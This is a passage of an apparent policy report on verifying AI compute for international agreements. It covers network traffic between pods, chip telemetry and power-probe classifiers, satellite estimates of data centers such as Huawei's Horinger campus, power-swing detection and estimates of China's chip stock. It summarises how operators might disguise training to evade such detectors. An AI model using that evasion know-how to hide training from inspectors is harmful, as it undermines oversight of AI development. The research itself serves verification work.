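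The form of parallelism between pods matters more than any of these. If a developer split one model across pods by layers, each token would cross the boundary as 16,384 numbers of 16 bits, about 33 KB, instead of as 17 bits. That is around 15,000 times as much data per token in each direction, about a hundredth of the ratio for gradients. Scher and Thiergart give a more cautious figure of 1,000 or more. They also consider low-communication training, in which pods exchange updates rarely and in compressed form. If such methods cut gradient traffic by a factor of 10,000, training would need about 13 MB per second, about 150 times as much as serving. The figure of 1.5 million therefore applies to conventional data-parallel training by a developer with no reason to limit communication.

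A study of data centers in orbit supports the same conclusion, though it was not about monitoring. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) examines whether satellites linked by lasers could compete with data centers on the ground. It concludes that serving models from orbit may be feasible but that training frontier models there is unlikely to be competitive. It cites a model of the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in which communication took 20% to 50% of the total time, depending on the generation of chip, even with the dense networks available on the ground.

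### A test on four chips

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin, working under Scher's supervision, tested the idea on real hardware. For *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, they rented two nodes with two Nvidia A100 chips each, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. They installed software on each node to record how much data crossed the link, then ran several jobs.

| Job | Traffic between the nodes |
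|---|---|
| Training two small language models | 2–3 GB per second |
| Answering text requests | About 10 KB per second |
| Generating images | Peaks near 700 KB per second |
| Low-communication training | Bursts of 150–200 MB per second, with almost nothing in between |

Training produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as text generation, but only about 3,000 to 4,000 times as much as image generation at its peaks. Generating short videos produced lower sustained traffic than generating images because each video took so long to compute.

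In the low-communication run, the nodes exchanged updates once every 500 steps, which cut the total data transferred from over 10 terabytes to about 100 GB. The researchers' alarm still flagged the run because they had set it to respond to sustained traffic above 1 MB per second. They tested only a basic version of this kind of training, and they say better versions might stay below that limit.

The comparison was also easier than a real one would be. The text model fitted on a single node, so the link carried little except requests and answers. The text and image services handled only one request every two seconds, and a busier image service might have crossed the 1 MB threshold. A larger text model could also exceed it. The researchers calculate that a node of 72 modern chips serving DeepSeek-R1, a much larger Chinese model, would need about 1.4 MB per second. Training that model would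 take roughly 130 GB per second in each direction, so the limit could be much higher and still distinguish training from serving. But a monitor would have to set the limit for each kind of service and revise it as chips improve.

The software is a more serious weakness. It ran on computers that the monitored party would control, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially spoofable. It also sampled traffic only every 15 seconds and did not cover every channel the nodes could use to communicate. In the prototype, training and serving looked very different, but the operator was honest and the models were small, so the result is weak evidence about a state that wants to hide a frontier run. A more convincing test would use tens of thousands of chips, or at least a few large pods, with measuring equipment the operator could not alter.

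### Workloads that blur the line

Serving a large model can also require very fast links, but mostly inside a pod. A model that does not fit on one chip has to be split for inference, as it does for training. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) compares ways of splitting models across a few chips and finds that pipeline parallelism produces the least traffic, while tensor parallelism can produce problematic amounts when the texts are long. Scher and Thiergart think that pods of around 128 chips may be efficient for serving. A monitor who found a cabinet such as Nvidia's NVL72, with 72 tightly linked chips, would therefore learn very little about whether the owner trains models. Links between such cabinets are more informative, because separate copies of a finished model can run without them.

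Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because most of the work is generating attempts, which is inference. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) treats the attempts as independent samples that different copies of the model can produce before combining gradients or statistics. Scher and Thiergart warn that if training came to consist mostly of generating material to train on, limits on the network might no longer slow it much. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a developer could make a model substantially more capable this way while staying under a bandwidth limit.

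Reinforcement learning still leaves some trace in network traffic, because the copies of the model that make the attempts need the updated parameters from time to time. If a developer refreshed a pod's copy of Llama 3.1 405B once an hour, sending the 810 GB would average 225 MB per second, about 2,600 times the traffic from serving text. But this traffic goes one way, and a company that often loads new models onto its servers would produce the same pattern. A monitor would therefore find it harder to tell reinforcement learning from this kind of serving than to tell pre-training from a chatbot.

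Some kinds of fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on a narrower set of data, send very little data between pods. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller number of added ones. If the added parameters came to 0.1% of Llama's 405 billion, each pod would exchange about 0.8 GB per step instead of 810 GB. A job that fit in a single pod would exchange nothing with other pods.

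Small experiments, which take up a significant share of AI developers' chips, can run inside a single pod, so a limit on links between pods cannot detect or prevent them. This matters little if the monitor is looking only for frontier runs, which would take a pod of 128 H100s centuries, but much more if the rule also covers fine-tuning or research into better training methods. Pods are also getting bigger and faster, so more training will fit inside one.

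A monitor could also mistake other work for training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's alarm threshold was lower than the traffic from loading a model before serving it. They did not test scientific work such as weather simulation, which can also run on AI chips and may need constant communication between them. A monitor who saw heavy traffic would have to rule out both model loading and scientific work before concluding that the chips were training a model.

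### Installed links and measured traffic

The prototype's 100-gigabit link was the same whichever job was running. Its capacity showed which jobs the chips could run together, but identifying the job they were running required traffic data.

Even during training, link capacity can far exceed traffic, as it did in Meta's cluster. Each chip had a 400-gigabit link, so a pod of 128 chips could send up to 6,400 GB per second. Scher and Thiergart's calculated traffic of 131 GB per second is about 2% of that. Meta needed some of the remaining capacity for other traffic, including activations and the extra gradient data that their estimate leaves out. But training needs fast links largely because chips need data promptly. At full speed, the pod could send its 810 GB gradient in 0.13 seconds. On links just fast enough for the average traffic, the transfer would take the full 6.2 seconds, and training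 would take twice as long if the chips had to wait for it.

Training traffic comes in bursts. Avesani and colleagues describe short periods in which the chips send data about as fast as the links allow, separated by periods of computation with almost no traffic. A monitor who measured only average use might think the network was nearly idle. The total data sent over an hour would be a better guide, since training on the scale of Llama would still move hundreds of terabytes into and out of each pod in that time.

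Installed bandwidth is most useful for ruling out training, which requires knowing how slow the links must be before training becomes impractical. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, October 2026) gives part of the answer. The study recorded the communications of real AI jobs on up to 4,096 chips, then calculated how long each job would have taken on slower networks, varying both bandwidth (how much data a link carries per second) and latency (the delay before data begins to arrive).

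The jobs responded very differently. In the model, training Llama 70B on 128 chips took about twice as long when bandwidth fell from 200 to 100 gigabits per second. The study reports that it took nearly 30 times as long at 20 gigabits. That figure is hard to reconcile with the stated baseline of 200 gigabits, because a tenfold cut in bandwidth can slow a job at most tenfold in a model of this kind. Even so, the job was clearly limited by its links. Training Grok, a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, on 4,096 chips was hardly affected by bandwidth but was sensitive to latency. Raising the delay between nodes from 4 microseconds to 1 millisecond, about the time a signal takes to travel 200 kilometers through optical fiber, increased the time per step from about 11 seconds to 31. Lower bandwidth and higher latency both had little effect on serving a small Llama model on eight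 chips.

The Grok result is consistent with frontier training needing fast links. Even the slowest network in the comparison gave each chip 10 gigabits per second, more than the roughly 8 that Llama's gradient traffic averages in Scher and Thiergart's example. Serving text needs about 0.005 megabits per second per chip, so Grok could have done without most of its bandwidth and still needed far more than a text-only service. A monitor could rule out training on the basis of link speed only if a cluster's links were several orders of magnitude slower than the best available, so proposals to cap bandwidth by treaty set the limit close to what serving needs.

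Bonato and colleagues' figures are also lower limits on how long each job would take. Their model leaves out congestion, which would make slow networks worse than the figures suggest. The model assumes that the software keeps the same communication schedule on every network, so engineers who adapted it to a slow network might do better.

The presence of fast links between pods is weaker evidence than their absence, since an owner may install them just to keep the option of training. Whether an owner does so depends partly on price. Bonato and colleagues put the network at roughly 20% of the cost of training frontier models, whereas van Berkel estimates that networking makes up 3 to 5% of the cost of building a one-gigawatt AI data center. These are shares of different totals, and the second is probably more relevant to an owner deciding what to build. At that price, a cloud company that expects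 to rent some of its chips to developers might well install training-grade links everywhere.

The need for fast links may increase as training runs grow. Epoch AI estimated that, with chips and methods like those of 2024, a three-month run of more than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would spend too much time moving data to use its chips efficiently. This limit is 40 times the compute of Grok 4's training run. Much larger batches could raise it to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Developers who approach either limit will have a strong reason to buy faster links or find training methods that need less communication.

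### Recognizing training from the chips themselves

A monitor can also look for signs of training in the chips' behavior. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. None of these readings reveals the model or the data. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and used them to build a classifier that distinguishes training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time.

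Training runs the model forward and then computes a gradient, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward run. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. An operator can spread this energy use over time but cannot avoid it.

In tests on held-out runs, the classifier recognized 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work, so a chip that is training a model is about 32 times as likely to be flagged as one that isn't. A monitor who thought there was a 10% chance that a chip was training a model would raise that to 78% after a flag, while one who started at 1% would raise it to only about 25%. A frontier run is easier to judge than a single chip because it occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, and random errors would not make nearly all of them look like training at once. Systematic errors could,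 because if the classifier misread an unusual inference job, it would probably do so on every chip running it.

Deliberately disguised jobs were harder to detect. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of evasion strategies, including some by an adversary who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% for the most difficult disguises when they were new to the classifier. Jobs that used several chips were much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of them, partly because the traffic between chips is distinctive. This is encouraging for detecting frontier training, although the largest machines in the study had eight chips.

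All of these results assume that the readings are genuine. The operator's own software normally reports them, so a monitor would need tamper-resistant hardware to rely on them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores whether timing and memory measurements could indicate activity even if the monitor trusts neither the chip nor its host computer.

Another solution is to measure the chip from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. Training stood out mainly because the chip draws less power while updating the parameters than during the rest of the step. A disguised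 form of low-rank fine-tuning was the hardest to recognize. The classifier caught it 48 to 88% of the time, and at least 98% once the researchers added a rule to look specifically for the update. The disguises they tested also slowed training by 28 to 69%, a serious handicap for anyone trying to keep up with the frontier. They tested only fine-tuning of existing models as examples of training, so it is unclear how well the method would recognize reinforcement learning.

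In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe for a different check, closer to how nuclear inspectors compare a plant with its declared design. His detector learned to recognize the operator's declared work, rather than training, and raised an alarm at anything else. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a good result for one chip running one small model. But at the same rate per chip, a data center with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a monitor would have to look for patterns across many chips instead of following up each alarm.

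The check also depends on the recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the detector raised an alarm during almost all idle time, so anyone using it would have noticed the mistake. When the recordings included some training, the detector could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Inspectors would therefore need some way other than the detector to be sure what the chips were doing during the recordings.

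## What can outsiders and inspectors see of a cluster?

An inspector can attach a probe to a chip's power cable only if the owner lets them into the building. Without that access, an outsider has to rely on what the data center looks like from outside and on records that other people keep.

| What a monitor can examine | What it can reveal | Whose cooperation it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of land, buildings, substations and cooling equipment | That a site exists, how fast it is growing, and roughly how much power it can use | Nobody's |
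| Images from aircraft and drones | The same equipment in finer detail, and sometimes whether it is running | Whoever controls the airspace |
| Permits | Generators, planned buildings, sometimes the owner | A government that publishes them |
| Electricity records | Power use over time | The utility |
| Sales of network equipment | The speed of the links someone has bought | Suppliers or customs authorities |
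| Racks, cables and traffic inside the halls | The number of chips, the links between them, and signs of what they are doing | The site's owner |

### Buildings, substations and permits

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes what an analyst can recognize in images with pixels 50 centimeters across or smaller. A data hall is usually the largest building in the area, with a flat, pale roof. A warehouse can look the same, but it has trucks and loading areas around its edges, where a data center has rows of backup generators and cooling units. Epoch AI's *Methodology* identifies a modern AI data center by its combination of cooling equipment, generators and a substation. Substations are harder to recognize when they are inside a building, as they often are in China and may be in the United Arab Emirates.

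Repeated images show the progress of construction, so a monitor can use them to check the owner's claims. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken 18 days before the announcement shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork seems to have neared completion only in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines in spring 2025, when the company had permits for 15. Analysts can also use substations to estimate power capacity. The local utility had given the capacity of one substation at the Memphis site as 150 MW. A later one looked about the same size, so an analyst could infer a similar capacity, which the utility's own plans confirmed.

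Once a hall has a roof, nobody can see the racks from above. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images of the foundations might show how many rows of racks the hall will hold. That would help estimate the number of chips, but not work out how the owner will link them.

Permits can fill some of the gaps. Data centers in the United States normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications list the number of generators and the power each can supply. Some also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the name of the owner. Generator capacity often matches the site's peak power demand, but Epoch AI warns that this is less and less true of the largest sites. Permits also describe plans, which can change, and many governments do not publish permits.

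### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so a data center's cooling equipment indicates how much power its chips can draw. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling in a satellite image and counts the units and their fans. It then uses each unit's floor space and the number and diameter of its fans to estimate how much heat the unit can remove, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.

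At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of cooling for every three gallons per minute, so that flow corresponds to about 212 MW.

The next step is to estimate IT power, which is the power for servers, networking and other computing equipment:

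IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI then has to decide which chips the building holds. It sometimes knows this from company statements, but usually infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. The number of chips follows:

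number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers. Finally, Epoch AI converts the chips to H100-equivalents using their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for an H100.

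### The estimate for Huawei's Horinger site

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry updated on 6 November 2026, applies the method to a Huawei campus in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia. Workers began clearing land in three zones in October 2023. Only two of the zones later gained enough cooling to suggest AI chips. By August 2026, Epoch AI judged that three buildings were operating.

| Building | Judged operational | Evidence besides a finished structure | Total for the site |
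|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 June 2025 | Colored blurs on cooling fans, a sign of movement | 42 MW, 19,000 H100-equivalents |
| 4 | 12 May 2026 | Blurred fans, parked cars | 87 MW, 41,000 |
| 5 | 18 August 2026 | Blurred fans | 170 MW, 81,000 |

Epoch AI also used smaller details in its timeline. In March 2026, water vapor hung over some of Building 1's cooling towers but not over Building 4's, and a crane still stood over Building 4. Epoch AI therefore did not yet count Building 4. It expects the site to reach 351 MW and 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

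Epoch AI needed more than satellite images to produce these figures. It also used company disclosures, the likely supply of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and a report that about 76% of the rack space in the area was occupied. If that report is wrong, the chip estimate is wrong too, even if Epoch AI counted the fans accurately.

The Horinger entry gives no margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures for data centers are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, that would mean about 120 to 240 MW, or 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents if the chip assumptions are right. Cooling capacity alone can differ from the model's estimate by up to a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. These results are encouraging, but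 they are not an independent test because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same data.

Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

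The type of chip matters even more than the fans. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data center with 150 MW of power and 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. By Nvidia's specifications, each GPU is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so the site has roughly 210,000 H100-equivalents. That is over two and a half times Horinger's total, on slightly less power. A monitor who knew the power of both sites but not their chips would wrongly rank Horinger higher.

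### How small a site can a satellite find?

*How to Catch a GPU* explains that larger clusters are easier to detect. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building that may cover only 2,000 square meters. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 it resembles ordinary air conditioning. The evidence for a detection limit near 10 MW comes from one classifier, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size.

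A cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 100 MW, well above this limit. But the Federation of American Scientists doubts that satellites can find even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. Both could be right, since a classifier might recognize every data center it is shown but also flag so many factories and warehouses across a country that nobody could check them all. Satellites are more dependable for examining a site once a news report, permit or informant has pointed to it. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that a monitor cannot confidently rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

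The growth of Epoch AI's catalog suggests how much persistent searching can find. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalog covered 46% of that capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and started with the United States.

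### What site power leaves out

If frontier training needs one very large site, a monitor who has searched thoroughly and found none has good reason to think that no run is under way. Finding one is much less informative, because the site could be used for inference instead. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, a 2026 review, describes the absolute power needs of training and inference as comparable, and Ardestani and colleagues note that Meta's cluster can do either. Among owners of 100 MW sites, site power may therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of training, which means it would barely change the monitor's estimate.

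Heat likewise can indicate that a cluster's chips are running, but not which job they are running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal drone images to help determine whether a data center is operating, and the Federation of American Scientists proposes studying thermal satellite images as well. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can resolve details about 3.5 meters across, which is probably enough to show warm roofs and chillers.

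A utility's records could show how electricity consumption changes over weeks. At hourly resolution, a long training run looks like a steady industrial load, as do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count of 137 such mines in the United States, some with capacities as high as 500 MW.

Even a monitor who knew the owner of every building in a country might not know which developer was using the chips. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from cloud providers, and Epoch AI says these arrangements are often secret.

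The speed of the links is the most important omission, because large-scale training needs fast links between pods and serving mostly does not. At Meta's site, each GPU has a 200-gigabit-per-second connection for general traffic and an 800-gigabit-per-second connection that carries data between GPUs through three levels of switches. Nvidia's reference design provides half as much bandwidth between GPUs. Ardestani and colleagues explain that Meta doubled it because it expected the cluster to become part of a one-gigawatt buildout. The extra bandwidth is a better clue to Meta's plans than the site's power, but a satellite image would not show it.

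Outsiders might get the same clue from purchases of network equipment. Meta's design uses two 400-gigabit network cards per GPU, or about 166,000 for the whole cluster, plus the switches that connect them. A supplier or customs authority could notice an order of that size. But its records might identify the buyer and not the site, and a cloud provider could place a similar order so that it can decide later how to use the cluster. Epoch AI's method does not use such records.

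### Do power swings reveal training?

Training produces a distinctive pattern of electricity use, which a monitor can detect if it measures power fast enough. Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia describe the pattern in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025). Chips draw close to their maximum power while they compute, but their power can fall almost to its idle level while they exchange gradients. All the chips in a job do this together, so the site's total power swings by tens or hundreds of megawatts, mostly between 0.2 and 3 times a second. *EasyRider* (2026) reports drops of 80 to 95% of the load in some large clusters.

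*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) suggests that inference may synchronize fewer servers than training and so produce smaller power fluctuations. The swings grow with the number of chips in the job, so a very large swing would suggest that many thousands of chips were working in sync. Unlike cooling equipment, power swings provide evidence of both a cluster's configuration and its use.

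Ordinary utility records are too coarse to show these swings in power use. Utilities typically compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, which can contain hundreds of swings. Instruments that monitor the grid for disturbances take readings more often, and Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, cite reports linking AI data centers to oscillations of about one cycle per second.

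In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a single meter at a site's power input could detect training. They simulated a data center in which one large job, either training or inference, ran alongside several small training jobs. Their detector looked for a regular cycle in power use and followed it as it sped up or slowed down. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of ordinary training runs and gave false alarms in 1% of cases without a large training run. The meter had to take at least two readings a second.

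Those rates imply a likelihood ratio of about 96, enough to raise a 10% probability of training to 91%. But a day has 288 five-minute periods, so a site that only served models would still set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the readings over a whole day and aimed for one false alarm per thousand sites. The most effective evasion strategy they found escaped detection in 13% of day-long simulated runs.

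These results are promising, but they come entirely from simulated data. Ko and Zhu based the training part of the simulation on published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real data center. Some legitimate work, such as processing a large batch of documents with a finished model, could also look like training. The simulated training steps lasted about 0.7 to 2 seconds, but Llama 3.1 405B's steps took about six seconds according to Scher and Thiergart's figures, so a monitor would also need to search for slower cycles.

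Operators also have their own reasons to remove the power swings, which can damage generators and destabilize the grid. Choukse and colleagues recommend smoothing them with a combination of software, chip features and energy storage. Meta has already done so on a large training cluster, where Ardestani and colleagues report that the swings disappeared completely and performance fell by less than 3%. Strong, regular swings are still good evidence of synchronized training, but their absence is only weak evidence against it, and will become weaker as more operators smooth their power use.

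### What inspectors could add

Inspectors inside a data center could replace many of these estimates with direct observation. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight sets of proposals for verifying AI agreements. Seven provide for on-site inspectors and five for tamper-proof cameras. The set by Baker and colleagues includes both.

Counting chips directly would avoid the errors of estimating their number from fans and power. Meta's design puts 72 GPUs in each pair of racks, so its 83,000 GPUs would fill about 1,150 pairs. Inspectors could open a random sample rather than every pair. If 5% of the pairs differed from the owner's declaration, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that differed.

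Tracing cables would show how fast the links are and which chips can work together. An inspector at Meta's site could see that each GPU had twice the usual bandwidth to the network between pods, and could follow the fiber from the racks through the three levels of switches. Random sampling works less well here because it could miss the few bundles of fiber that join two halls into one cluster, so inspectors would need to check all the main connections.

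They could then compare the site with a declared design, as nuclear inspectors do at centrifuge plants. The physical layout is unlikely to change quickly. Ardestani and colleagues consider it impractical to move racks of GPUs after installation, because Meta would have to re-lay much of the fiber and interrupt the cluster's work. Occasional visits might therefore be enough to check the layout, with cameras to detect changes between visits, though the owner can still change what the chips are doing at any moment.

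Baker and colleagues rely mainly on instruments and people to check how a cluster is used. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors could compare it with the jobs the owner had declared. Power meters and similar sensors would help inspectors estimate the site's total computation. If the declared jobs accounted for only 70% of that total, the owner would have to explain the other 30%. This accounting may be imprecise, since Kimpson and colleagues caution that energy use places only a weak limit on how much computation a determined adversary could have done.

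Baker and colleagues think states could start interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers with relatively little preparation, but they expect operators to be able to get around taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Owners would also worry about inspectors stealing models, data or code, so the devices would have to analyze what they collect without revealing it, and both sides would have to trust the devices.

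Even a simple count of chips would be more useful if inspectors knew how many the owner should have. This is one argument for tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding the buildings that house them.

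## What does a national chip count show, and what does it miss?

A country cannot train a frontier model without AI chips, and only a few companies make them. A monitor who knows how many chips a country has made, bought and rented can therefore estimate its total compute without finding its data centers. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking chips would be a more reliable way to check an international agreement than looking for the buildings that house them.

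### The case for tracking chips

Small data centers are hard to find. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Satellite images become useful for finding data centers only at about 10 MW. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so three years later the same capacity would need only about 1.5 MW. If a government could train one model across many such sites, a monitor who watched only large data centers would miss the training run.

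Chips are also closer to what an AI agreement would regulate. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that more than 80% of data center electricity went to work other than AI. Inspectors who visited every medium-sized or large data center would spend most of their time in buildings without AI chips, some of which run governments' classified networks. AI's share has probably grown, but inspectors would still have no reason to visit buildings without AI chips.

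Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips that AI depends on. A monitor could record new chips as they left those factories, before anyone could hide them.

Scher and Thiergart also recommend monitoring data centers, which they think may be enough when nobody is trying very hard to deceive the monitor, as in most domestic regulation. They prefer to monitor chips largely because they are worried about a government spreading a secret training run over many sites. If that were impractical, only large clusters would matter, and the difficulty of finding small ones would be much less important.

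### How analysts estimate the number of chips

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so analysts usually work backward from money. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI uses a simple formula:

number of chips = revenue from that type of chip ÷ average price

Nvidia reports its revenue from computing products every quarter and gives some indication of which types sell. Prices come mostly from analysts and the press. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company earned $100 billion from 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), or $25,000 each. Other reported prices for an H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000. The estimated number of chips is revenue divided by price, so assuming $40,000 instead of $20,000 halves the estimate.

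Epoch AI uses different methods for other companies. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements. It estimates the price per chip from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts' estimates. It leaves out Nvidia's gaming chips, although some people use them for AI.

Huang's statements allow a rare check on the method. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which are good estimates for figures derived from revenue. But a Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100s, so undercounting Blackwells by 460,000 misses more than a million H100-equivalents, and overcounting Hoppers by 300,000 offsets only part of that.

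Chips that have been sold may not be running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these would have been operating if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six.

### How many chips does China have?

A national total is harder to estimate than a world total, because the analyst also has to work out where the chips went. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026), Aqib Zakaria added up the compute that Chinese organizations get from their four sources.

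| Source | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Estimates of legal imports are less uncertain than estimates of smuggled chips because legal imports appear in the accounts of public companies. The top of the range is 1.4 times the bottom for legal imports and seven times the bottom for smuggled chips. News of one alleged scheme, involving servers from the American company Supermicro, raised Zakaria's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

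Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median for smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations pointed to almost 300,000 that had gone missing or been diverted. Epoch AI reduced this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. Guided partly by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, it assumed that investigators had found between 10% and 80% of the total, a range that can by itself change the estimate eightfold. A second calculation, based on the number of sellers in China and how much each sold, gave a similar result, but the two share some cases and so are not fully independent.

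Trade records support the view that the publicly known cases are only part of the total. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States asked Malaysia in March 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, warns that its tally of diverted chips almost certainly understates the true volume because it includes only chips explicitly mentioned in the available documents.

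Domestic production causes a different problem, because a finished AI chip needs memory as well as a processor. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, calculates that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make tens of millions of processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) a year for Huawei's Ascend chips if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, because Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. Both estimates could be right, so a monitor who judged Huawei's output by SMIC's capacity could overestimate it many times over. The supply of memory would be a better guide.

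A chip count can be inaccurate even when only a few factories make the chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites an estimate that, after export controls came into force, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend dies for companies secretly acting for Huawei. TSMC says it complied with the rules. The case is the most serious objection to relying on the small number of factories, because TSMC is one of the best-known companies in the industry and is based in a place that cooperates with the United States, yet many dies still seem to have reached a buyer who should not have had them. A monitor would have to count chips at the factory and also track them after they left.

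The day after Zakaria's article, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, which added up the workloads that China's AI companies appear to run. It also came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the second author describes this method as less precise and more reliant on guesswork, and figures this uncertain could easily match by chance.

The total also depends on whether "China's compute" includes chips in other countries. These make up over a third of it, and without them the estimate falls to about 1.8 million. Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with data centers abroad. A reader of the article disagreed, and the objection seems sound. A developer who rents a whole cluster in Malaysia can run a training job entirely inside it, so only instructions and results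 need to travel to and from China.

### What H100-equivalents leave out

Even an exact total would leave out large differences between chips, because the conversion to H100-equivalents is based only on peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its best chips at the time, but with very fast memory. China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Yet Zakaria notes that an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving a finished model. For that purpose, China's H20s might match more than 1.5 million H100s, nearly seven times the number in the total.

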